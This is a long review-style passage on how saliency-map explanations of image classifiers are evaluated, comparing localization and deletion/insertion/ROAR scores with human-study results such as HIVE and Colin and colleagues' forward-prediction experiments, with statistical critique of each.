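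Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00 percent, and the six who used nearest images averaged 76.67 percent. The gap is larger than among lay people, but a t-test on the reported means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.09, so it could easily be due to chance. No expert worked without an explanation, so the comparison can't show whether Grad-CAM helped or hurt them.

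### What the correlations can show

Nguyen and colleagues correlated each map's localization scores with the accuracy of the people who had seen it, using Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation maps of 150 photographs per dataset. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, accuracy correlated with IoU at r = 0.22, with weakly supervised localization at 0.15 and with the pointing game at 0.21. The other nine correlations, for Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, were between −0.12 and 0.07.

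With 150 images, the correlations of 0.22 and 0.21 are statistically significant when tested alone. Neither is significant after a standard correction for running twelve tests, although that correction is too strict here because the three metrics score the same maps. The 95 percent confidence interval for 0.22 is about 0.06 to 0.37. Each image got only about two answers, so the measured correlations probably understate any real relationship. But a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only 5 percent of the variation in people's accuracy, and the other three combinations of method and dataset showed no similar correlation.

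A more serious limitation is that the classifier had labelled all 150 photographs correctly. Nguyen and colleagues had to restrict the test this way because the boxes mark the true class. If the network calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, there is no lorikeet in the picture to draw a box around. When every label is right, the correct decision is always to accept it, so "accuracy" here measures only how often people accepted the label. The correlations therefore cannot be used to judge whether well-localized maps help people catch errors.

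A positive correlation could even reflect a harmful effect. If a map that lies on the object just makes people accept more labels, better localization will appear to raise accuracy on correctly labelled photographs, and a study that tests only those will miss the drop in accuracy on mislabelled ones. The results on the dogs suggest that this is plausible.

The classifier's confidence may also have produced some of the correlation for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. The 150 photographs included equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-confidence cases, and people with Grad-CAM accepted 98, 90 and 79 percent of them respectively. The low-confidence photographs often showed partly hidden objects or several objects at once. If Grad-CAM also localized worse on those, its scores would rise and fall with acceptance even if nobody looked at the maps. Correlations within each confidence level would help separate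 these explanations, but Nguyen and colleagues pooled the three levels.

People may not need the map to recognize everyday objects. On ImageNet they often accepted correct labels even when the map's IoU was below 0.2, presumably because they could see that the picture showed a teapot, for example. Not needing the map would weaken the correlation between people's accuracy and any property of the map, including its faithfulness.

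The study is therefore weak evidence that automatic metrics in general fail to predict human benefit. It correlated three localization scores with acceptance of correct labels, for two attribution methods and one network, and did not test deletion or insertion. Its comparison between groups is stronger evidence against the proxy assumption, because it includes wrong labels and shows that a heatmap that ignores the classifier can serve people about as well as Grad-CAM.

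### Choosing between four maps of the same photograph

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) collected judgements on both correct and incorrect predictions. Its 19 studies, each with 50 online participants, covered Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations. One of these, BagNet, also produces heatmaps. The photographs came from ImageNet and CUB, which covers 200 bird species.

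In their agreement task, participants saw a photograph with the map for one prediction and rated on a four-point scale how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Half the predictions were wrong. With Grad-CAM maps on bird photographs, participants believed 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 percent.

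The distinction task was meant to make this kind of credulity harder. Participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and chose the one for the correct class. The task hid the class names so that participants could not answer from general knowledge. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants chose the right map 71.2 percent of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly and 26.4 percent when it had not. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2 and 30.0 percent. The maps therefore barely helped participants find the right answer when the network was wrong.

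Kim and colleagues scored the Grad-CAM maps with the pointing game, the energy pointing game and IoU. Even without human data, the averages in the supplementary material for *HIVE* show a problem with these scores, which barely differ between the map for the right class and the map for the network's second choice. On correctly classified ImageNet photographs, the pointing game counted a hit on the object 95 percent of the time for the right class and 93 percent for the second choice. The energy pointing game scores were 0.27 and 0.26, and IoU was 0.60 for both maps.

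The pointing game was designed to check whether a map finds the requested object among several. Many ImageNet photographs show one large object, so almost any map will point to it, even a map for the wrong class. A high score on these photographs is therefore weak evidence that the map shows why the network chose one label over another.

When the network misclassified a bird, maps for the predicted species hit the bird 83 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for maps of the true species. Anyone who used the pointing game to decide which label to believe would be slightly more likely to choose the wrong one. The score is working as intended, since both labels refer to the same bird in the same part of the picture.

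These averages also cast doubt on what the pointing-game correlation in Nguyen and colleagues' study can tell us. If their Grad-CAM maps hit about as often, 150 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs would contain only seven or eight misses, and a correlation of 0.21 would depend on how a dozen or so people responded to those few pictures. (Their network and selection of photographs were different, so the true number of misses may have been higher.)

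In the agreement task, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and how well its map localized the object. This counts somewhat against the idea that people find a map persuasive merely because it lies on the object. The paper gives no coefficients, so it is hard to say how strongly. Each study used about 100 photographs, and five people judged each one, which is enough to rule out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

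In the distinction task, participants' choices had no meaningful relationship with the localization scores either. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because the four maps of a photograph localized about equally well. That seems right for ImageNet but less so for birds. When the network was right about a bird, the correct map hit the bird 92 percent of the time and the runner-up 74 percent, and participants usually chose the correct map. When the network was wrong, the map for the true species localized worst, and participants did no better than chance. Group averages for people's choices and localization do rise and fall together.

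Brightness could explain this pattern just as well. Kim and colleagues scaled the four maps together so that differences in intensity stayed visible, and the predicted class may often have had the brightest map. When asked which class the network had predicted, participants identified it for 53.6 percent of the misclassified birds, about twice the rate expected by chance. Identifying the prediction didn't help them work out whether it was right.

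*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE on the grounds that people differ greatly when asked to rate vague concepts on fine-grained scales. This criticism is mainly about the questions on prototypes, which are example patches that some of the tested classifiers compare with the photograph. It could also apply to the confidence ratings in the agreement task, and noisy ratings would be another reason for a near-zero correlation. It doesn't apply to the distinction task, where participants pick one map and are either right or wrong.

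### Medical images

Neither study involved clinicians or medical images. Radiology would be well suited to testing localization scores, because experts already outline tumours and other findings on scans. But it is hard to find studies that score saliency maps against these outlines and also measure how the same maps change clinicians' decisions. No evidence comparable to the two studies above supports the claim that greater overlap between a map and a lesion leads to better diagnoses.

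The results on everyday photographs may not carry over to medical images, where localization scores could better predict how much a map helps people. A small nodule on a chest X-ray is easier to miss than a bee-eater that fills half a photograph, so a map that points to the nodule could help a radiologist even if the network had reached its answer some other way. The score would then be useful in its own right, as a measure of whether the map directs attention to the right place.

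Small findings also make the scores harder to interpret. In a ResNet that takes images 224 pixels wide, Grad-CAM starts from a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each 32 pixels across. If only one cell is active, standard linear interpolation to full size turns it into a blob wider than the cell. Even if that blob were centred exactly on a nodule 20 pixels wide, only about 28 percent of the map's intensity would fall inside a box around the nodule. The energy score would therefore be low, even though a radiologist could see at once which spot the map highlighted.

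## How deletion and insertion scores work and where they go wrong

Perturbation scores change the pixels that a map ranks highest and record how the network's output changes. They don't require a box around the object, and a map that marks the snow under a husky can score well if the network used the snow. For this reason, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed deletion and insertion in *RISE*.

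### From pixel flipping to areas under curves

The earliest version worked on two-tone images, where removing a pixel meant flipping its value. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues extended it to colour photographs. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random colours one at a time, starting with the most salient. After each replacement they recorded the network's score for the class it had predicted. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7 percent of the image.

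Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For one image it is

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed from k = 0 to L

where f is the class score, x₀ is the intact image, xₖ is the image after k replacements and L is the number of replacements. The AOPC of an attribution method is the average over all images. Higher is better, because a good map finds the regions whose loss hurts the score most.

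Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion score continues until nothing is left:

1. Rank the pixels by saliency.
2. Run the network on the intact image and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Set the next batch of pixels to zero, run the network again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

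With n equal steps and a probability of pₖ after step k, the area is

deletion = (1/n) × Σ (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ)/2, summed from k = 1 to n

A lower deletion score is better. Insertion uses the same formula but starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most salient first, so a higher score is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred starting image for insertion and a plain fill for deletion. Inserting pixels onto a plain canvas can create sharp edges, so the network might classify an oval patch as a balloon. Blurring avoids such edges, but it suits deletion badly because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

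### A four-patch example

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dark husky on snow "wolf" with a probability of 0.9. Map A ranks the photograph's four patches in the order foreground snow, background snow, body, head, and map B ranks them in reverse. The table gives invented probabilities for "wolf" as patches are replaced with black in one run and with white in another.

| Patches replaced | Map A, black | Map B, black | Map A, white | Map B, white |
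|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Deletion score | 0.35 | 0.5625 | 0.6625 | 0.3375 |

When black replaces the deleted pixels, the average probabilities for map A's four steps are 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a mean of 0.35. Map B's mean is 0.5625. Lower is better for this score, so map A ranks first. Map A also ranks first on AOPC, where higher is better, with 0.52 against 0.35 for map B.

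White fill reverses the maps' ranking, although the network and the maps are the same. White fill barely changes snow, and black fill barely changes a dark dog. If the network relies on both the snow and the dog, each map is partly right, and the fill color determines which part the score can detect.

Insertion onto a black canvas gives map A 0.5625, which was map B's deletion score, and map B 0.35, which was map A's. The scores swap because restoring patches in map A's order produces the same images, in reverse, as removing them in map B's order. So if both scores use the same fill value, a map's insertion score equals the deletion score of a map with the opposite ranking.

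Monotonicity is a related metric. It adds pixels from the least salient to the most salient and checks whether the class probability ever falls. Both maps in the example pass with black fill, so the metric can't separate them. On real photographs almost every map fails. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no result with a percentage. (Another version of monotonicity uses the uncertainty of the probability estimate instead of the probability itself.)

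All these procedures use only the order of the pixels. Two maps that rank the pixels identically get the same scores, even if one shows the snow in bright red and the dog in pale pink while the other shows both in nearly the same red. A person might draw quite different conclusions from the two maps.

Some other metrics do use the saliency values. A catalogue by DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes a group of metrics that change some pixels and compare the change in the output with the saliency of those pixels, usually by correlation. These metrics also have to replace the original pixels with something, so they share many of the problems below.

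### Images unlike the training data

Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the class probability may drop only because the network was never trained on pictures altered in this way.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. Their network classified 76.68 percent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced 90 percent of the pixels, chosen at random, with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

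*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion partly because deletion starts with the real image, while insertion starts far from it. But only the first few deletion steps stay close to the real image. A full deletion curve ends on a blank image, and the late steps count as much as the early ones. Stopping at 15.7 percent, as Samek and colleagues did, reduces this problem but ignores how the map ranks the rest of the image.

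Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the most salient pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy drops, the better the saliency method scores. They tested 18 methods and variants on three datasets, removing 10 to 90 percent of the pixels and training five networks each time.

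By this test, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were all worse than choosing pixels at random, and SmoothGrad was no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. One squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

ROAR solves the problem of unfamiliar images by training a new network on the altered ones, but the maps explain the original network. Suppose the original network recognises wolves by the snow and ignores the muzzle. A faithful map marks the snow, ROAR removes it, and the new network learns to use the muzzle. Accuracy barely falls, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence can have this effect, and look for a sudden drop in accuracy once all of it has been removed.

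*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. For example, a hole in the shape of a dog can still show that the image contained a dog. And because ROAR gives one accuracy for a whole dataset, it can't be used to test whether people do better on the images with more faithful maps.

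Yao Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD ("remove and debias") in 2022. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the removed area harder to detect. ROAD doesn't retrain the network, so it takes far less computation than ROAR. But if the removed area is a patch of snow in the middle of a snowfield, ROAD will fill it with something that looks like snow, and the network may go on using it.

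Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute ROAR's odd results partly to negative values. Methods such as Integrated Gradients give a pixel a negative value when it counts against the label. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first, so strongly negative pixels stay in the image. These pixels often lie on the object, because many classes share features, and a new network can learn from them.

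They solve this by keeping the most salient pixels and removing the rest. In their fastest version, they retrain only the network's last layer, on a tenth of the training images, to stay closer to the original network. They estimate that this is 100 times faster than retraining the whole network.

In their small experiments, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets, as they had expected from its mathematics, and they count this in the test's favour. On ImageNet with a transformer, a newer type of network, it did about as well as random selection, which they suspect is due to a weakness in Integrated Gradients. Both readings may be correct, but the results can't show whether the test is sound if successes are taken as evidence for the test and failures as evidence against the attribution method. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels with full retraining,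 which separated the methods much less clearly than removing them.

### Fill values that favour one method

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion alongside their own saliency method, RISE. RISE multiplies the photograph by thousands of random masks that dim parts of it down to zero, then averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the model gives the masked photograph. The resulting map highlights regions that lower the probability when they are dimmed to zero, which is almost exactly what deletion rewards. This gives RISE an advantage over Grad-CAM, which never alters the image.

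On the ResNet-50 network, RISE had a better deletion score (0.108) than LIME (0.122) or Grad-CAM (0.123). The shared fill value makes RISE's lead of 0.014 over LIME hard to interpret, but can't fully explain it, since RISE also scored better than LIME on insertion, which uses blur (0.727 against 0.694).

Cai and colleagues argue that the fill value should match the method. Integrated Gradients explains the output relative to its baseline, so replacing pixels with any other value tests something the map doesn't describe. This is reasonable for checking one method, but it makes methods hard to compare. Their own experiments used the Integrated Gradients baseline as the fill value, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad have no baseline to match.

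Setting pixels to zero is also ambiguous. Many networks take images whose colours have been shifted so that the dataset's average is zero. Setting a pixel to zero after that shift makes it the average colour instead of black, so two laboratories that both report replacing pixels with zeros may be running different tests.

The usual advice is to try several fill values. Stassin and colleagues tried black, white and two kinds of random value on ResNet-50, and compared the resulting rankings of twelve methods using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

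Tau stayed above 0.85 for every pair of fill values compared when whole patches were removed, but it was below 0.2 for some pairs when individual pixels were removed. At a tau of 0.2, two rankings put 60 percent of pairs of items in the same order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Trying several fill values shows this instability but not which ranking to believe.

### Confident and unconfident predictions

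A deletion curve starts at the network's original probability, so a low original probability leads to a low area under the curve. If every probability in the black half of the table were halved, map B's score would fall from 0.5625 to 0.28. That would be better than the 0.35 map A got on the original photograph, even though map B's ranking is worse.

The same thing can happen between networks. For all four methods that Petsiuk and colleagues compared, both deletion and insertion scores were lower on VGG16, an older network, than on ResNet-50. The VGG16 maps therefore look better by deletion but worse by insertion, as one would expect if VGG16 simply gave lower probabilities. Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that the values were better for ResNet-50, but that is true only for insertion.

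The classifier's confidence could distort a comparison between these scores and human performance, as it may have done with Nguyen and colleagues' localization scores. Their participants accepted fewer of the correct labels when confidence was low, and low-confidence photographs will also tend to have lower deletion and insertion scores. Because a low deletion score counts as good but a low insertion score counts as bad, good deletion scores could appear to predict worse human performance, and good insertion scores better performance.

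Dividing each curve by its starting probability fixes the arithmetic in the example, and Cai and colleagues report that normalised versions of the AOPC already exist. But dividing by a small probability magnifies noise. Normalising also doesn't correct for differences between photographs in how the evidence is spread. If three patches each suffice for the label "wolf", the probability can't fall quickly, whichever map is used.

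### Scattered pixels and smooth blobs

Removing the top 10 percent of pixels in a speckled gradient map leaves small holes scattered across the photograph, whereas the top pixels in a Grad-CAM map are clustered, so removing them cuts out a whole region.

Without retraining, removing scattered pixels often does more damage than removing a connected patch, whether or not the pixels mattered. Stassin and colleagues observe that gradient methods usually beat other methods on deletion-type metrics because their maps are sparse, and suggest using these metrics only to compare methods with similar maps. Deletion and insertion also favor different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence*, which introduces an attribution method, tested it with finer and coarser grids and found that sharper maps improved the deletion score, while more spread-out maps improved the insertion score.

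Retraining reverses the advantage, because a new network can learn to guess a missing pixel from its neighbours and so loses little accuracy when the removed pixels are scattered. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that, in ROAR tests on small images, accuracy did not fall for Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation until 70 percent of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation did best. The paper's own method did slightly worse than those two, but matched them when its maps were smoothed.

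*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; workshop version 2026) reports the same bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and ROAD. These two methods are the best-known fixes for plain deletion, and they therefore err in the opposite direction from it.

Researchers can remove squares instead of single pixels, as Samek and colleagues did, or blur every map to the same degree before scoring it. Either makes the comparison fairer, but the score then describes a coarser map than the one people would see. If researchers show participants a finely speckled map but score a blurred version, a weak correlation between the scores and how much the maps help people is hard to interpret.

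### How far automatic metrics agree

If several metrics measured faithfulness well, they would rank attribution methods in roughly the same order. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* on 10,000 tiny images, using a small network that sorts them into ten classes. They compared the plain gradient, Gradient times Input, SHAP (which divides the output among the pixels using a rule from game theory), deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation), and an edge detector that ignores the network.

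When the most salient pixels were removed first and replaced with the average colour, Gradient times Input had the best AOPC. With random colours, SHAP did. When the least salient pixels are removed first, a good map should keep the class probability high for as long as possible. The order reversed in this test, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranking highest and Gradient times Input last.

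The edge detector succeeds because it gives low values to large areas of plain colour, and painting a plain area in the average colour destroys very little. A program that uses no information about the network can therefore get the best score on a metric that is supposed to measure faithfulness to it.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each metric ranked the methods consistently from image to image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same on every image and 0 if it varies at random. Researchers often treat rankings with an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, or 0.37 with the edge detector excluded. The method with the best average score may well produce a worse map than another method for a particular photograph.

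Scores on single images also depended heavily on the image. When the most salient pixels were removed first, the rank correlation across images between the AOPC scores of any two of the four real methods averaged between 0.47 and 0.67. Tomsett and colleagues count this agreement between methods as a kind of reliability, and so does *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of their tests. But it makes the scores less useful for predicting which maps help people, because part of each score measures how easily the model's output changes on that image, regardless of the map.

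Another of their results fits this reading. For SHAP, the AOPC from removing the most salient pixels first correlated at 0.77 with the AOPC from removing the least salient first. A high value is good in the first case and bad in the second, so maps that scored better on one measure tended to score worse on the other. Fragile images would produce this pattern, because the model's probability for them falls quickly whichever pixels are removed first.

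Tomsett and colleagues warned against generalising from one small network. Stassin and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 14 metrics, using nine attribution methods and 2,000 images from each of two datasets. Six of the metrics were meant to measure faithfulness, but no two of those six correlated significantly in every combination of network and dataset. The two that agreed most on ImageNet both correlate saliency with the drop in probability, and had a tau of 0.82 on one network and 0.73 on the other. Removing pixels and removing patches gave rankings that correlated significantly on the small images (0.79) but not on ImageNet.

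Some real agreement may have gone undetected, because the study compared only twelve methods and corrected for multiple tests, which makes significance harder to reach. The results for dummy maps are stronger evidence against the metrics. Stassin and colleagues added three dummy maps to their nine real methods: random values, an edge detector and a bright spot in the middle of every image. None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three near the bottom. The random map, which amounts to removing pixels or patches in random order, ranked well on ResNet-50, and the bright spot ranked best or worst on monotonicity, depending on the dataset.

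### Randomizing the network

A simpler test doesn't remove any pixels. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and redrew the maps at each stage. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when that learning is erased. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed almost the same while the upper layers, which combine simple patterns into objects, were randomized.

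This is strong evidence against using Guided Backpropagation to explain why a network chose one label over another. Its maps look crisp because they trace edges and textures, much as an edge detector does. People might still find the maps useful for seeing what is in the picture.

Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a map can change completely when the weights change and still have marked the wrong pixels in the trained network. In Stassin and colleagues' experiment, random maps scored very well on a metric based on this test because they are different every time. The test is best used to exclude methods, and it can't rank the ones that remain.

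### When a low correlation would count against faithfulness

Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.2 between deletion scores and people's accuracy. If the score's errors are unrelated to how much the maps help, then

r(score, benefit) = r(score, faithfulness) × r(faithfulness, benefit)

A result of 0.2 could mean that the score tracks faithfulness well (0.9) but faithfulness hardly matters to people (0.22). It could equally mean that the score tracks faithfulness poorly (0.4) but faithfulness matters a good deal (0.5). Telling these cases apart requires measuring separately how well the score tracks faithfulness.

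The scores' errors may also be related to how much the maps help people, which is worse than unrelated errors. Plain deletion gives higher scores to maps made of specks, so if people find specks hard to read, the score could correlate negatively with their performance even if more faithful maps help them. ROAR gives higher scores to blobs, which could create a positive correlation unrelated to faithfulness.

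A low correlation counts against faithfulness only if the score passes some checks on the network and images in the study. It should rank random maps and edge detectors below methods that are known to work, and its ranking should hold when the fill value or patch size changes. Researchers can also check whether it ranks more accurate maps higher on a hand-built network like Zhang and colleagues'. If it doesn't, that would be a good reason to drop the score.

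A study that compares individual images needs to separate the map's effect on the score from the image's. Tomsett and colleagues scored 100 random pixel orders for every image to get a baseline. Subtracting each image's baseline from its score would remove much of the effect of fragility and confidence. The adjusted score must still be reliable enough to correlate with other measures.

The score should also be computed on the maps and photographs that participants saw. Dasgupta and colleagues show that faithfulness, as they define it, depends on which inputs the system receives. For example, an explanation of an animal recogniser that leaves out marsupials may be faithful enough in North America but misleading in Australia. An average score over thousands of random ImageNet photographs is therefore a poor substitute for scores on the photographs a study chose because they were easy, hard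 or mislabelled.

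## Perturbation scores tested against human performance

Insertion and deletion test how well a network classifies a photograph when some of its pixels are missing. People can classify the same masked photographs. Researchers can then rank attribution methods by people's results and by the network's, and check whether the two rankings match.

### Recognising faces from the most salient pixels

Biessmann and Refiano made this comparison with ten photographs of happy and angry faces. They ranked each photograph's pixels with the plain gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation and Guided Backpropagation. Each participant worked through all 30 resulting series of masked faces, each of which revealed more pixels at every step.

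People did best with Guided Backpropagation and worst with the plain gradient. The gap was widest when about 15 percent of the pixels were visible. It disappeared above 45 percent, where people reliably recognised the expression with every method.

For each of the same face photographs, Biessmann and Refiano ranked the methods by the classifier's cross-entropy loss, which is low when the classifier gives the correct expression a high probability. The order of the methods was not stable, and for most mask sizes they did not differ significantly. The plain gradient, which was worst for people, was sometimes best for the classifier.

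The study concludes that metrics computed without people don't represent what people find useful. But its classifier could hardly do the task. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), a longer version of the study, reports that on 114 unmasked faces the classifier recognised 67 percent of the happy ones and 47 percent of the angry ones, or about 59 percent overall. Always answering "happy" would have been right 61 percent of the time. With ten photographs and a classifier this poor, an automatic score would probably be unstable even if the maps were perfect.

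The score also has a flaw that matters more when the classifier is often wrong. Suppose the classifier mistakes an angry face for a happy one because the teeth are showing. A faithful map keeps the teeth visible, so the classifier stays wrong and the loss stays high, whereas a map that hides the teeth might get a better score.

The human ranking is more stable, but the experiment measures how recognisable the remaining pixels are, not whether participants understood the classifier. They never saw the classifier's answers and could do the task without knowing it existed. Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges, so its top pixels probably outline the mouth and eyes, and an ordinary edge detector might have done just as well.

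The 2019 version also reports that, on faces the classifier got wrong, people tended to give the same wrong answer more often with Guided Backpropagation. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as people following the algorithm's mistakes. However, people had only two expressions to choose from, so any wrong answer on those faces matched the classifier's. People also chose "I don't know" less often with Guided Backpropagation. Answering more often would produce more matching errors even if the pixels revealed nothing about the classifier's reasoning.

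### The same task with food and animals

Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, ran a similar experiment with about 3,200 online workers. They used a ResNet-50 network and photographs, 300 of food and 950 of animals. Workers first saw 5 percent of a photograph's pixels and either chose a label from a list or answered "I don't know". If they didn't get it right, they saw more pixels. Ten workers judged each combination of photograph and method.

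Lu and colleagues also included pixels in random order as a control, which the face experiment lacked. They plotted people's accuracy against the share of pixels visible and scored each method by the area under the curve. Grad-CAM scored highest, with 0.64 on food and 0.75 on animals, compared with 0.33 and 0.35 for random pixels. The order of the methods was the same with one worker per photograph as with ten, so noise in the human ranking matters little here.

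Lu and colleagues compared this ranking with four automatic scores based on a network's accuracy. Two keep the most salient pixels, as insertion does, and two remove them, as deletion does. In each pair, one score uses the original network and the other uses a newly trained one. The table gives Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders, between each score and the human ranking. The correlations are calculated from the areas that Lu and colleagues report. The first two columns count the random order as a fifth method, and the others leave it out.

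| Automatic score | Food, with random | Animals, with random | Food, without random | Animals, without random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep top pixels, original network | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Remove top pixels, original network | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Keep top pixels, new network | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Remove top pixels, new network | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The score that keeps the top pixels and uses the original network matched human performance best. It is also the score most like the human task, since the network and the workers are given the same kind of picture. With five items, a correlation of 0.9 or stronger, positive or negative, arises by chance about 8 percent of the time, so neither dataset is convincing alone, but their agreement adds some support.

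The scores based on new networks are harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues altered both the training and the test photographs, but Lu and colleagues altered only the training ones. Their new networks were therefore tested on photographs unlike those they were trained on, which is the problem retraining was meant to solve.

Much of the agreement comes from Grad-CAM. Lu and colleagues think people did well with it because it reveals connected regions instead of scattered dots. Connected regions also help the network. On food, the keep score with the original network was 0.67 for Grad-CAM and 0.34 for the next best method. When the top pixels were removed, the connected regions put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, and it scored worse than the random order on food.

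The other three methods, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, all produce fine-grained maps. On each dataset, the keep score put one of their three pairs in the wrong order, which is not much better than guessing. The methods in the face experiment were also all fine-grained, which may be another reason the classifier's results there didn't separate them.

A keep score may therefore be a reasonable way to predict which methods reveal recognisable pieces of a photograph, but that doesn't mean people learn anything about the network.

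### Learning to predict a classifier

The experiments of Colin and colleagues come closer to measuring understanding, because they used forward prediction and showed no maps on the test photographs. The first of their three tasks used the husky classifier that relies on the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third used a standard ImageNet network that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes.

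Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and analysed the results of 723, about 30 in each condition of each task. They excluded anyone who failed a practice session with heatmaps, a quiz on the instructions or a check question during the experiment, so the results cover only people who had shown they could read a heatmap.

The table gives the Utility scores, where 1 means that people did as well as those who trained without maps.

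| Map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On huskies and wolves, people did significantly better with Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad than without maps. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly on leaves, and no method helped on foxes.

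The null result for foxes is fairly informative. The analysis of variance that Colin and colleagues report implies that each group's average accuracy had a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain from the plain gradient, the best method, runs from about −6 to 6 points. The maps are therefore unlikely to have raised accuracy on the foxes by nearly 10 points, as SmoothGrad and the plain gradient each did on the leaves.

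Colin and colleagues then plotted Utility against faithfulness, measured as 1 minus the deletion score so that higher was better. The relationship looked weak and may have been negative. The methods that helped least on huskies and leaves had some of the best deletion scores. In a supplement, they also tried insertion and μFidelity, which correlates the saliency of sets of pixels with how much the output changes when those pixels are altered. Neither predicted Utility better than deletion. They published scatter plots but no correlation coefficients.

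They found this "rather alarming", and suggested that too much focus on faithfulness may make explanations less useful.

### How much six methods can show

The data don't support a conclusion that strong. On the leaves, the six methods' average accuracies have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and each average has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could account for most of the spread. The reliability of the averages is about 0.2. Even a metric that perfectly captured the methods' true usefulness would be expected to correlate with these averages at only about 0.4, and the data for the foxes are no better.

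Only the husky and wolf task separates the methods well. Its reliability is about 0.8, so a perfect metric should correlate with human performance at about 0.9. But the task provides only six data points, and pooling all 18 from the different tasks brings in differences between the tasks.

Deletion's bias towards scattered pixels could also explain a negative relationship. On huskies and wolves, the three methods that helped significantly were Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad, whose maps are coarser or smoother than the plain gradient's. But the bias can't be the whole explanation, because Insertion tends to favour smoother maps and was no better at predicting Utility.

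Ranking the methods by Utility gives one order for huskies and wolves and another for leaves. The Spearman correlation between the two orders is about −0.13, so no single ranking could correlate above about 0.66 with both. A deletion score can rank the methods differently in each case, however, because researchers can recompute it for each network and set of photographs.

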